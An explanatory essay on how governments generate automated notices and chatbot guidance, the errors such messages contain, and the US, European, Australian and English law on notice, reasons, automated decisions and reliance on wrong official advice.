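# Automated Government Messages to Citizens: Legal and Ethical Risks, and Safeguards

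## How governments generate messages, and how the messages go wrong

Public authorities write to people to grant a pension, stop a benefit, ask for a document or explain a rule. Software has done much of this writing for decades. Orr (2000), in *Application helps SSA meet the letter of the law*, reported that the US Social Security Administration produced nearly 250 million notices a year. Roughly 2 million of those needed special attention because information was missing or the law required particular wording.

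Most such letters are automated notices, which software assembles and sends to people about their own cases, usually to report a decision. In automated guidance, software answers people's questions with general information about rules or services. US federal agencies use it to respond to tens of millions of inquiries about the law each year, as law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky write in *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance* (The Regulatory Review).

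Suppose a state called Westmark pays a monthly family benefit that ends when monthly income rises above $2,100, except in the 12 months after a pregnancy. Ana gave birth seven months ago, and a raise has just brought her income to $2,300 a month. She keeps the benefit until her baby's first birthday, but if a message leads her to believe otherwise, she could lose five months of payments.

### Four ways of producing a message

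An automated notice usually starts as an entry in a case system. A caseworker, or a data feed from employers, enters a recipient's new income. An eligibility program compares it with the limit and records the result with a reason code, a number linked to a fixed sentence that gives the reason for the decision. If the income is over the limit, a second program inserts that sentence, the recipient's name and the date into a termination letter template and sends the letter to the printer. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Programs Codes*, a list for Medicaid (the US public health insurance for people on low incomes), pairs code 195 with the sentence "You are ineligible because your monthly income exceeds the needs recognized by this agency." Code 099, for miscellaneous cases, produces only "You do not presently meet eligibility requirements."

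According to the Social Security Administration's *MCS* (2021), a staff manual for one of its claims systems, the system reads the decision data, identifies the type of notice (such as an award or a disallowance), chooses the heading and language, and assembles stored paragraphs. Each paragraph has a six-character code, and the Social Security Administration's *Modernized Claims Systems (MCS) Universal Text Identifiers (UTIs)* (2021) explains these codes. In SEIR02, for example, SEI stands for self-employment income, R marks a paragraph that staff must request, and the digits help determine where the paragraph goes in the letter. If no stored paragraph fits, staff can type their own.

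The system then prints a review code on the first page. A letter coded "C" goes to the mailroom without review. Other codes hold the letter for human review because the software found a fault, the letter is incomplete or an employee typed free text. These checks catch badly assembled letters, but a well-formed letter based on a wrong income figure, or on a case record that omits Ana's pregnancy, would presumably still get a "C".

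The reason a caseworker selects can matter as much as the letter's wording. Under instructions from NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, the caseworker selects a denial reason and the system generates and mails the letter. Sometimes the software does not produce the correct reason for changing or ending a benefit. In that case, NCDHHS's *DHB-DSS 8110 Desk Reference Tool* (2025) sensibly requires the caseworker to file a helpdesk ticket and take no action until guidance arrives.

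A scripted assistant is a chatbot that chooses among answers written in advance. Blank and Osofsky describe two models. In the first, a decision tree, Ana clicks "family benefit", then "my income has changed", then "above $2,100", and reaches a stored answer. If the designers never wrote a question about pregnancy, no path leads to the exception. In the second, she types "I got a raise and I have a baby, do I lose my money?", and software sorts the question into a category such as "income change" or "new child" and returns the text for that category. Machine learning may do the sorting, but a person wrote the answer. Scripted assistants typically fail by giving a correct answer to a different question.

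A generative assistant uses a language model to compose each answer afresh. A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the likely next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. On its own, it would answer Ana from patterns in its training text, which may be out of date and from any source. Developers therefore add retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant documents and the model then writes an answer from them. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, uses this method.

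In a common version, developers first split the official web pages into short passages. They convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. When Ana types her question, the software converts it the same way and finds the handful of passages with the closest embeddings. It gives these to the model with an instruction such as "answer from these passages only, and decline if the answer is not there". Declining to answer is called abstention. The model then writes the reply, often with links to the pages.

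Each step can fail separately. If the income limit is in one passage and the pregnancy exception is in another, the search may return only the first, and Ana then gets a fluent summary that is faithful to that passage but leaves out the exception. The model can also hallucinate, meaning that it states something false or unsupported by its sources. It predicts text word by word without checking whether the resulting sentence is true, so it can produce "24 months" as fluently as "12 months". Retrieval makes this error less likely because the instruction then contains the right number, but it doesn't rule it out.

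A statement can meet one part of that definition without meeting the other. For example, a model might copy last year's limit from an official page that nobody updated, so the statement is false but has a source. A model might also give the correct current limit from its training when no retrieved passage contains it. A check that only compares answers with sources would pass the false statement and flag the true one.

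Officials can also use a language model to write a first draft. When Ana writes in, an official puts her letter and the relevant policy into a drafting tool, which returns a reply. The official reads it, corrects it and sends it in the office's name. Reiter (2024) explains in *Natural Language Generation* that developers often have a person check and correct the text where accuracy matters, because neural models can produce inaccurate text and are hard to control. One of his examples is a system that drafted summaries of medical consultations for doctors to edit. Those doctors had just spoken with the patient, whereas an official working through a pile of correspondence may know far less about Ana. Omissions are also hard to spot in a draft, because every sentence in it may be correct.

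Models also add unwanted text. *LLM Based Multi-Agent Generation of Semi-structured Documents from Semantic Templates* (2024) describes a system in which a model filling in templates for public administration tended to add greetings and a conclusion. The developers proposed an extra instruction to forbid them. Unlike a stray "sincerely", an added sentence about appeal rights would be harmful.

### From form letters to language models

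Template letters are the oldest form of natural-language generation, in which software produces text in human languages. They involve no machine learning, because a person writes every sentence and sets the conditions under which it appears. Reiter counts templates as the simplest rule-based systems and notes that a word processor's mail-merge function can handle the most basic ones. Software that constructs its own sentences came out of research on machine translation in the 1960s. The first commercial system, FoG, went into use in 1992 to write weather forecasts.

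Work on administrative text dates from the same decade. *Natural Language Processing for Transparent Communication Between Public Administration and Citizens* (Magnini, Not and colleagues, 2000) presented two projects, GIST and TAMIC. GIST generated instructions in several languages for filling in forms. TAMIC was an interface that a clerk used to look up information with the citizen taking part. Both projects kept a professional involved. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's project database, GIST produced drafts for writers and translators to revise, and TAMIC's clerk would translate the citizen's enquiry into a form that the system could process.

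*Multilingual generation of administrative forms* (Power and Cavallotto, 1996) describes how people used GIST to write forms. Someone writing a pension form built a model of its content by choosing from menus, and the software turned that model into English, Italian and German drafts. One partner in the project was the province of Bolzano, in a region of Italy where official documents must set Italian and German side by side. Each question could have an applicability condition, so that the one about a previous surname applied only to married women. An exception like Ana's would have been an explicit condition in such a system, whereas in a generative assistant it is a clause somewhere in the web pages, which the search may miss.

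*An NLG System for Constituent Correspondence* (Kolkey, Dong and Bybee, 2019) describes PoliScribe, rule-based software that several dozen US legislative offices used to reply to people who had written for or against a bill. A staff member enters the bill number and the politician's position. The software fetches the bill's title, sponsors, committee assignments and votes from public databases, picks one of several dozen templates, merges short sentences into longer ones and fills in the values.

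It also estimates how the constituent will feel about the news. When a bill that both sides supported fails, the letter may begin a sentence with "Despite my best efforts", but none of the inputs the paper lists records anyone's efforts. A human-written rule meant to sound sympathetic can therefore produce an unsupported statement, even without a language model.

Interest shifted to prompting large language models after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. According to the OECD's *Text Simplification for Citizens with GenAI*, Italy's social security institute, a GIST partner in the 1990s, has since started using generative AI to put the service pages of a portal with 45 million users into plain language.

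### Three legal kinds of message

The same method can produce messages with different legal effects. General guidance explains a rule to everyone: "The benefit ends above $2,100 a month, except within 12 months of a pregnancy." Individual advice applies the rule to one person's facts: "Your raise does not affect your benefit before your baby's first birthday." A decision notice reports what the authority has done or will do: "We will stop your benefit on 31 March."

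Only the notice announces a change in Ana's payments, and lawmakers and agencies set requirements for it. Under US Medicaid rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, any notice that denies, suspends or ends eligibility must follow a separate regulation on notices. *Written Letters*, from Arizona's Medicaid agency (AHCCCS), lists what a denial letter must contain, including the effective date, the reason, the legal references and the deadline for requesting a hearing. If the reason is income, the letter must also show how the agency calculated that income. A bare sentence like the one for Texas's code 195 would not meet these requirements. The list does not apply to a chatbot's general answer, because that is not a denial letter.

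The line between guidance and advice is harder for the reader to see. If Ana clicks through five questions about her household and the screen shows "You do not qualify", the software has only matched her clicks to a stored text, but she will reasonably take it as an answer about herself. Blank and Osofsky warn that agencies make automated guidance seem more personalised than it is. Readers may take a reply with an official's name under it the same way, even if a model drafted it entirely from general web pages.

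### Six errors in one short rule

The simplest error is a false statement. A generative assistant wrongly writes that the pregnancy exception lasts 24 months, and Ana plans a second year around money that will stop. In a template letter, one wrong keystroke can cause the same kind of error. If the caseworker picks the code for a missing form when the real dispute is about Ana's income, she spends her appeal proving that she returned the form.

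A message that omits an exception can mislead even when its words come straight from the rule. If Ana read "The benefit ends when monthly income rises above $2,100," she would give up, and nothing in the sentence would make her suspect that it was incomplete. Blank and Osofsky found that both decision trees and question-sorting tools can leave out exceptions. Official source texts have the same defect. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) noted that a sentence on eligibility in the state's Medicaid manual was inaccurate because it left out deductions from income. A generative assistant that retrieved such a sentence could mislead people even if it repeated the sentence faithfully.

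Figures can go out of date even when the rest of the rule stays the same. Suppose Westmark's limit was $2,000 last year. The old number makes no difference to Ana, who is above both limits and exempt from both. Her neighbour Ben earns $2,050 and has no exception, so he keeps his benefit under the new limit but would lose it under the old one. After a change, staff have to update every template, scripted answer and web page that contains the number. If an old page stays in the collection a generative assistant searches, a search by similarity of meaning doesn't automatically favour the newer page.

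A correct rule from the wrong jurisdiction is perhaps the hardest error for a reader to catch. The neighbouring state of Eastmark has a benefit with the same name and a six-month exception. Ana asks how long she can keep the family benefit after a birth but doesn't say where she lives. The two states' pages are worded almost identically, and the search returns Eastmark's. The answer links to a genuine government site, so at seven months Ana concludes that she is too late.

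The order and layout of a message can mislead even when every sentence is true. A letter's first page might read, "Family benefit ends when income is above the limit. Your recorded income is $2,300," while the exception appears on the fourth page, under "Other Information". The Social Security Administration's system uses that heading. It arranges paragraphs in a fixed order according to their codes, and text that staff type on a topic with no code goes under "Other Information" unless they choose the code that puts it at the top. Many recipients probably do not reach page four, since people read bad news about their benefits under great stress, as the FNS, the US agency responsible for food aid, points out in its guide to notices.

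The last error is leaving unclear what kind of message the citizen has received. When Ana logs in to her benefit account, an assistant displays the message, "Based on your income, you are no longer eligible for family benefit." This might be general guidance loosely applied to her record, a prediction of her next review's outcome, or the decision itself. If it is the decision, Westmark's 30-day appeal period has begun; otherwise, her payments continue and she has nothing to appeal yet. The message doesn't give an effective date or mention a hearing, so Ana decides to wait for a proper letter.

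## Legal analysis: notice, reasons and when a letter is a decision

Ana is right to wait for a proper letter, because the law requires more of a decision notice than of any other official message. These requirements come from the Constitution in the United States, and from data protection law and national rules on giving reasons in Europe. An Australian court has also had to decide whether a computer-written letter that appeared to announce a decision was legally a decision.

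### Notice that a person can use

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law. The leading case on notice began in 1947, when the Central Hanover Bank asked a New York court to approve its accounts for a fund that pooled 113 small trusts. Approval would end the beneficiaries' right to sue over mismanagement during the period the accounts covered, but the bank told them about the case only through a newspaper notice that did not name them.

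In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court required notice "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" of the case and give them a chance to object. The sender must use a method that someone who wanted to inform the person might choose. The bank could use a newspaper notice for beneficiaries it could not trace, but it had to write to those whose addresses it had. In 1982 the Court applied the same test to evictions in Kentucky and found that the state had not given tenants adequate notice.

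*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) addressed what a notice must tell people, whereas *Mullane* had mainly concerned how to reach them. New York City stopped welfare payments without first letting recipients argue their case in person. The U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before payments stopped, because an eligible person could otherwise lose the means to live while waiting for one. It also required "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons". The recipients were disputing the city's facts or the way it had applied its rules to them, and they could do neither without knowing those facts and rules.

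In Goldberg, the Court found nothing wrong with New York's letters because a caseworker also discussed the doubts about eligibility with each recipient. The Court thought the combination of a letter and a conversation was probably the most effective way to inform people. Automated notices often arrive without such a conversation, so the case gives little support to an agency that sends only a short letter.

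Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost in money and staff time.

George Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing before his disability benefits stopped. He lost, partly because those benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. But the Court also relied on the agency's practice of telling recipients its reasons, summarising the evidence and letting them respond before it stopped their payments. The Court therefore assumed that Eldridge would get a decent explanation when it denied him an earlier hearing.

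### A letter with no figures

Suppose Ana's neighbour Ben earns $2,050 a month, and the income limit for family benefit is $2,100. A caseworker types his income as $2,500, and Westmark writes to him, "Your family benefit will end because your income is above the limit." Ben remembers last year's limit of $2,000, so the letter looks right to him and he doesn't appeal.

All three factors favour including the figures in Ben's letter. He has a lot at stake, since the benefit is for people with low incomes. The risk of error is also high, because the letter leaves out the wrong figure, which he is the person best placed to spot. If it had read "We counted $2,500 a month; the limit is $2,100," he could have caught the mistake in seconds. As for cost, the eligibility program already has both numbers, so printing them requires a change to the template but no extra hearings.

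An agency would have a better argument for leaving out the full calculation if Ben had three jobs and several deductions, since it might fill a page. But Arizona requires the calculation in its Medicaid denial letters. The litigation over Florida's Medicaid notices involves similar questions about what a letter must explain.

The same figures would not help Ana, who needs to know about the pregnancy exception. Her letter would correctly show $2,300 against a limit of $2,100, and she would probably conclude that she had no case. Westmark can't list every exception without burying the useful ones, but it can use the Mathews factors to choose which to include. A line about pregnancy adds almost no burden and could save a new parent months of payments, but a line about an exception that applies to a handful of people may not be worth the space.

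Lawyers could dispute whether Mathews is the right test for a notice. In *Dusenbery v. United States* (2002), the Supreme Court used Mullane to decide whether the government had done enough to tell a prisoner that it planned to keep cash it had seized, though that case concerned the notice's delivery rather than its wording. Ben would also have a strong argument under Mullane, because an agency that really wanted him to be able to object would print the number.

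These rules apply to the letter because notice is part of the procedure for taking the benefit away, but they don't apply in the same way to general guidance. If a chatbot wrongly tells Ana that the exception lasts six months, Westmark has not yet taken anything from her. Whether it must compensate her for any loss she suffers by believing the answer is a separate legal question.

### Reasons and explanations in Europe

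The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. National authorities mostly follow national rules, although EU law can require them to give reasons when they apply it. In Germany, an authority must normally state the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision. Authorities that issue many similar decisions or use automatic equipment are exempt if the circumstances of the case do not call for reasons. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one and courts sometimes require reasons as a matter of fairness.

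The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds rights that apply across the EU but cover fewer decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or the law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

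Article 22(3) gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, but its wording covers only decisions based on contract or consent. A benefit authority would normally rely on legal authorisation instead, so if Westmark were an EU country, Ana would have to look for her safeguards in the law that authorised the automation. The GDPR's preamble lists an explanation and a right to challenge among the safeguards whichever of these grounds applies, but a preamble guides interpretation and doesn't create rights by itself.

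Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, but the Viennese court handling the case saw clear signs that the assessment actually used had rated her as not creditworthy.

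The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the company used. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, and the company cannot refuse to explain because the system is complex. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A public authority that buys its eligibility software would presumably face the same rule if it invoked the vendor's trade secrets.

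Telling Ana what would have changed the result could help her more than giving her the two income figures. The explanation might read, "Your benefit would have continued if your income had been $2,100 or less, or if our records had shown a pregnancy in the past 12 months." But the program can only support this explanation if it checks for pregnancies. If its designers forgot the pregnancy exception, an accurate explanation of its logic would mention only income, and Ana would have to know the law already to notice the omission.

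The ruling also does not settle what an authority must include in the letter that first tells someone of an unfavourable decision. It concerned Article 15, which gives people a right to information when they ask for it. Ana might therefore have to request more information to understand her letter.

Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the authority reached the decision, not on who or what wrote the letter. If a program ends Ana's benefit by itself, Article 22 applies even if a clerk types the letter. The decision is not solely automated if a caseworker properly considers her case and then selects a reason code, even though software writes every word she reads. Many automated notices therefore fall outside these GDPR rules.

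The hard case is when a caseworker approves whatever the software recommends. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA. The court treated a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to deal with someone. By analogy, a recommendation that officials almost never overrule might also count as an automated decision.

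### The letter that was not a decision

All these rules assume that the letter reports an actual decision. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the letter appeared to report a decision that nobody had made.

Joseph Pintarich had filed several tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office billed him about A$1.16 million, made up of roughly A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and an official, Ian Celantano, handled the request.

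The two men spoke by phone in early December. Pintarich recalled Celantano telling him that if he could pay by February, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank. But Celantano's own note recorded that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest.

Celantano then keyed details into a bulk-letter template, one of hundreds in use. He did not read the letter before the system sent it. The letter, dated 8 December, carried a Deputy Commissioner's name. It began with thanks for the promise to pay "your outstanding account" and continued, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43". It described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was about A$17,000 more than the tax alone. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest came to be in the letter.

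Pintarich took the letter to mean that this payment would clear his whole debt. His bank relied on the letter when it lent him money, and he paid the full sum on time. The tax office then told his accountant that it was still reviewing the interest. In May 2015 it refused most of his request and demanded A$344,604.90 within 14 days. It later described the letter as "issued in error", and in 2016 it waived part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already waived the interest in December 2014 and had no power to decide again.

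All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich about what the letter naturally meant, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay but had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly thought that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and make people less able to rely on official letters. But they said that such mix-ups were unlikely to happen often, and that an authority would usually need evidence to show that its letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

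Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision, and he thought the letter met both tests. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a wrongly typed version without checking it, the office could not have disowned it, and Kerr saw no difference when a template caused the mistake. Court orders also remain decisions even when they fail to express what the judge intended. He added that software already makes some official decisions without any human thought, so a definition that depends on it may soon be out of date.

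The majority raised a serious concern that, if the letter alone settled the matter, a typing error could give away more than A$300,000 of public money without anyone having considered it. The tax office could have addressed this by arguing that the letter was a decision but an invalid one, because it rested on a mistake, but it chose not to. That argument would have taken the letter at face value and left the office to show what was legally wrong with it, which seems fairer than making the outcome depend on an official's unspoken thoughts. Celantano also had hundreds of templates to choose from and did not read the resulting letter, which weakens the claim that such cases will be rare.

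The majority's reasoning could harm people who rely on automated letters. Suppose a template wrongly tells Ben that Westmark has waived an old overpayment. Westmark could return months later and prove that no official ever considered the waiver, and nothing in the letter would have warned him. The reasoning might also help a claimant. If software stopped Ana's benefit and no official had reached any conclusion about it, she could argue that there was no decision and that her payments should have continued, unless a statute let the software decide.

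At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to rely on contract or estoppel, a rule that can hold a party to a statement someone else has relied on. He then tried to add both arguments, but all three judges refused because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at trial. Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, reported that in October 2018 Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success. A senior tax official later admitted that the affair was "a bad look", and a tax journal article, *‘It is a bad look’*, took its title from the remark.

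### Reform in Australia since Pintarich

Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, treated the case as a test of whether older legal doctrines still suit computerised government. By then, Parliament had been authorising automated decisions in individual statutes for years. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a 2001 provision lets the head of the social security department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 instances of legislation that authorises automated decisions, with uneven safeguards.

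The OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts federal legislation, advises that a system needs express legal authority to make a decision under a statute. The law must also name a responsible person, usually by treating the system's decision as that person's own. Such a clause removes the need to find a mental process when software makes the decision. It is not clear that this would have helped Pintarich, though, because the software in his case made no decision and only produced a letter that did not say what the official meant.

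A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme went further. It would allow automation even where a decision involves discretion or forming a state of mind, Barlow reported in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*. That comes close to letting a computer supply the mental process that the Pintarich majority required. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that the bill passed in August amid denials about automation.

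Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. In 2023 a royal commission recommended one after investigating Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The commission wanted a clear route to review and plain-language explanations of automation on departmental websites. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on a new statutory transparency duty in *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026). The duty requires organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions. That might tell someone in Ana's position that a program uses her income, but not why it stopped her benefit.

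Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has proposed a broader law. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes mandatory human oversight of high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would also have to explain automated decisions to the people affected, which is the requirement most relevant to letters. OPAX lists the bill as still before parliament. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support it while it works on its own safeguards.

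### Does a correct decision excuse a poor explanation?

An official might object that an explanation matters only when the decision is wrong. Suppose Carla, another Westmark resident, earns $2,600 a month and no exception covers her. A vague letter has not cost her any money she was entitled to, and if the decision were cancelled, Westmark would only make it again.

Courts and lawmakers give this argument some weight. German law lets an authority supply missing reasons later, and courts there generally won't cancel a decision over a procedural fault that plainly made no difference to the outcome. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that pupils suspended without a fair procedure could recover no more than one dollar if their suspensions were justified, unless they proved that the unfair procedure itself had harmed them. They were still entitled to the dollar, because the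 right to a fair procedure did not depend on whether they would have won. A poor explanation is therefore still inadequate when the decision is correct, although the remedy may be smaller.

The objection also assumes that someone already knows the decision is correct. Westmark believed its decision was correct when it wrote to Ben. Only Ben could have told it that the decision was wrong, and he needed to see the $2,500 figure first. In CK's case, the CJEU similarly tied the right to an explanation to her ability to contest the decision, and she did not have to prove the decision wrong before getting one.

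Even Carla can lose out if her letter doesn't mention the limit. If her employer cuts her hours in June and her income falls to $2,000, she qualifies again, but the letter has given her no reason to reapply. The tax office may have been right to refuse most of Pintarich's request, but he had already borrowed the money by then.

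## Legal analysis: who bears the loss when official advice is wrong

Pintarich had a letter about his own debt, but someone who acts on a general answer from a website or chatbot has less evidence to show a court and often has no remedy. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, notes that people in the United States have little legal recourse when informal guidance misleads them, whether or not a computer produced it.

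Two legal doctrines could shift the loss from the citizen to the state. Estoppel could stop an authority from going back on what it said, and negligence law could make it pay for a careless statement. For claims to US federal money, however, the courts have ruled out estoppel, and Congress has barred negligence claims over careless statements.

### Richmond and the out-of-date form

Charles Richmond was a welder for the US Navy in San Diego until 1981, when he retired on a disability pension because of poor eyesight. He then drove a school bus part-time and earned about $12,500 a year. He would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay. The rule had required two consecutive years of such earnings, but Congress reduced this to one year in 1982.

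When Richmond had the chance to work overtime in 1986, he first asked a specialist in the Navy's personnel office how much he could earn. The specialist described the old two-year rule and gave him an official form that set out the same rule. The form had been correct when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal pensions, published it in 1981. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986, and OPM stopped his pension for six months, which cost him $3,993.

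In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, by seven votes to two, an appeals court's order that OPM pay Richmond. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion relied on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which lets money leave the Treasury only as a statute allows. No statute allowed a pension for someone who had earned too much, so no court could order one, however unfair the result. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, later cited the decision in refusing a woman's request to change her type of retirement, "regardless of the equity of her argument".

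The Court had ruled the same way before without mentioning the Clause. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a federal insurer's agent told a farmer that his whole wheat crop qualified for insurance. Part of it was reseeded wheat, which a regulation excluded, and no one noticed the mistake until he had lost the crop. Five justices held that the regulation bound him whether or not he knew of it, because the government had published it in the Federal Register, its official journal. Justice Jackson dissented, writing that a farmer who read everything in that journal would never have time to plant.

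In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the Supreme Court let the government recover Medicare overpayments that resulted from wrong advice. A home-care provider had asked the private insurer handling its Medicare claims how to treat certain grants. The insurer gave the wrong answer, and the provider was overpaid for three years. The Court expected the provider to know the rules and noted that the provider was losing only money it should never have had.

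Another reason the Court ruled against the provider was that the advice was oral. The justices thought that putting advice in writing makes its author reflect and lets others review it. That reasoning fits a letter or a scripted assistant, because a person wrote the text and could check it, but not a generative assistant, which produces written answers that no official has thought about.

It also matters whether the advice overstates or understates what the law provides. Suppose Westmark follows the Richmond rule. If its chatbot tells Ana that the pregnancy exception lasts 24 months, she can't make Westmark pay for a second year, because no law provides that money. But if the chatbot says six months and she gives up her claim, the law does provide the money she is missing, and her problem is more likely to be a missed deadline.

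In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security official wrongly told a woman that she was not eligible for a benefit, so she did not file a written application in time, and the Supreme Court refused to excuse her. In 1989 Congress changed the law for later claimants. If misinformation from an "officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration stops people from applying, the agency treats them as having applied on the day they received the misinformation or the day they became eligible, whichever is later. A chatbot is not an officer or employee in the ordinary sense, so its users would have to argue that its words came from the staff who wrote or approved them. That is easier to show for a scripted chatbot than for a generative one.

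### Control of public money against fairness

The best argument for the rule is that it stops officials from changing the law. If an official's statement could commit public money, officials who disliked a benefit cut could undo it by telling people it did not apply to them. A corrupt official could do the same for a friend. Kennedy also noted that the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for many wrongs, excludes claims for misrepresentation. Congress had apparently considered paying for bad advice and decided against it. Congress could still help individuals by passing private bills, and sometimes did.

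Justice Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose, because he felt bound by Merrill, but he called the majority's use of the Appropriations Clause "nothing but a red herring". Congress had already set aside money for disability pensions, and the dispute was only about the rules for paying it out. Stevens doubted that the Court would apply its rule to a hypothetical disabled serviceman who joins the reserves on an official promise that his pension is safe and then loses it permanently. Richmond's own loss was milder, since his extra work in 1986 raised his earnings about $7,400 above his average for the previous four years.

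Justice Marshall, who dissented with Justice Brennan, would have awarded Richmond the benefits. Richmond had asked the right question and followed the answer, and the mistake was entirely the government's. Marshall pointed out that courts had left open the possibility of estoppel for almost 30 years without any noticeable drain on public funds, and that they could reserve it for the worst cases. He also thought it odd that the majority feared officials would mislead people on purpose while assuming, elsewhere in the same opinion, that they were conscientious.

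The worry about favouritism seems weaker for a public chatbot, because an official is unlikely to try to help a friend by giving the whole country a wrong answer. The worry about cost is stronger. The Navy specialist misled one man, but an error in a stored answer can reach thousands of people before anyone notices. If 10,000 of them lost what Richmond lost, compensating them would cost about $40 million. Under the current rule they bear that loss themselves, and most can probably afford it less easily than the Treasury could.

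### Legitimate expectation and GOV.UK Chat

English courts are more willing to hold a public authority to its word. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a care home where it had promised a severely disabled woman a home for life. The doctrine is called legitimate expectation, and claimants must first show that the authority's statement was clear, unambiguous and "devoid of relevant qualification", the usual test from the tax case *MFK Underwriting* (1990). A taxpayer who asked for a ruling must also have disclosed all the relevant facts.

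HMRC, the British tax authority, can sometimes go back on advice it has given. According to the consumer group Which?, HMRC accepts that wrong advice may bind it only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on the advice and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC looks at whether the advice was clear and unconditional and directly influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would end up worse off.

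Some taxpayers do succeed. The legal publisher Bloomsbury reports that in *Murphy v HMRC* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that taxpayers could legitimately expect a tax concession to apply without a six-year time limit. But an error in the guidance is not enough. *The reliability of HMRC's guidance* (Kapacee, 2019) describes the case of Aozora, a company that could show that HMRC's guidance was wrong but could not show that it had specifically relied on it.

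The doctrine also has a limit similar to the rule in Richmond, because an English court will not normally order an authority to do something it has no legal power to do. HMRC has some room to honour wrong advice because it has discretion over how it collects tax, but a benefits office applying fixed conditions has less. Ana would therefore probably lose her second year of payments in England too.

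GOV.UK Chat shows how hard the test is to meet. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns for taxpayers who can't afford advice, asked the chatbot whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot answered that no tax would be due (LITRG, *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). But the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the increase in the house's value.

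The chatbot's answer looks clear and unqualified on its own, but Which? reports that the app is labelled as experimental, repeatedly warns that AI can make mistakes, and prompts users in each answer to check the linked guidance. HMRC would surely argue that these warnings qualify everything the chatbot produces. It could add that the question left out facts that affect the tax, such as whether the giver had lived in the house. It might also argue that the statement was not its own, since the Government Digital Service runs the chatbot. Richmond met a similar argument early in his case, when the Merit Systems Protection Board noted that he had asked the Navy, not OPM.

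In another of LITRG's questions, an imaginary pensioner with a pension of £33,000 asked whether to give back a winter fuel payment. The app's answer began with a confident no, which is right only if the pensioner has no more than about £2,000 of other taxable income, because the limit is £35,000 of total taxable income. Later, the answer included a suggestion to check whether income was over the threshold. A court would read the whole answer, so a claim based on it would probably fail even without the app's general warnings.

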